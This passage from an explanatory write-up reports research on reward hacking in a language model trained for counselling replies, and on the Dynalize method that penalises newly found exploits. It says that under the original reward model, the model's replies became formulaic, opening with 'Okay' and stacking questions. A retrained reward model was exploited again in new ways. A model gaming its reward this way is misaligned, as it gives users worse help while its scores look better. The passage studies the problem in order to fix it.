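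When they trained a language model on the reward alone, its reward kept rising, but its score on MindEval peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. MindEval is a separate benchmark that rates counselling conversations on a scale of 1 to 6. The model's replies had become formulaic. About 60% opened with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start of training, and many asked several questions at once.

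Their main method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five training steps, another language model reads a sample of responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for any new one. A judge then subtracts points from responses that show these habits. With Dynalize, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

This process also gave Baldo and colleagues a list of exploits and thousands of examples. They built about 15,000 new same-prompt pairs, each with a preferred response that triggered no penalties and a rejected response that triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model.

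The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before, so the test showed almost no change. When a language model was trained on the new reward, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the bad habits that appeared differed from the earlier ones. The new pairs may therefore have corrected some of the faults they targeted, leaving the language model to exploit others.

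How Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred responses may have contributed. The responses had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so they probably contained exploits that weren't yet on the list. The new pairs would have taught the reward model to prefer some exploits and reject others. Preferred responses written by a human expert, or produced by an edit that removed only the fault, might have worked better, though both can introduce their own shortcuts.

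More generally, the result suggests that developers can't rely on a fixed set of rejected responses to cover everything a language model will find when it trains against the reward. This includes mismatched and edited negatives, which target faults that somebody chose or that an earlier model made. Held-out pairs may contain few of the responses that optimisation produces, so to test such a fix, a developer has to optimise a language model against the new reward model and measure the results independently.

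Changing the data may still be useful. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, on one task, with a private reward model, and didn't test mismatched negatives or tie pairs. A reward model that a language model eventually exploits can still be better than another if the language model improves further before exploiting it. Liu and colleagues' reward models trained with added mismatched negatives led to better answers in best-of-64, though they might not withstand longer optimisation.
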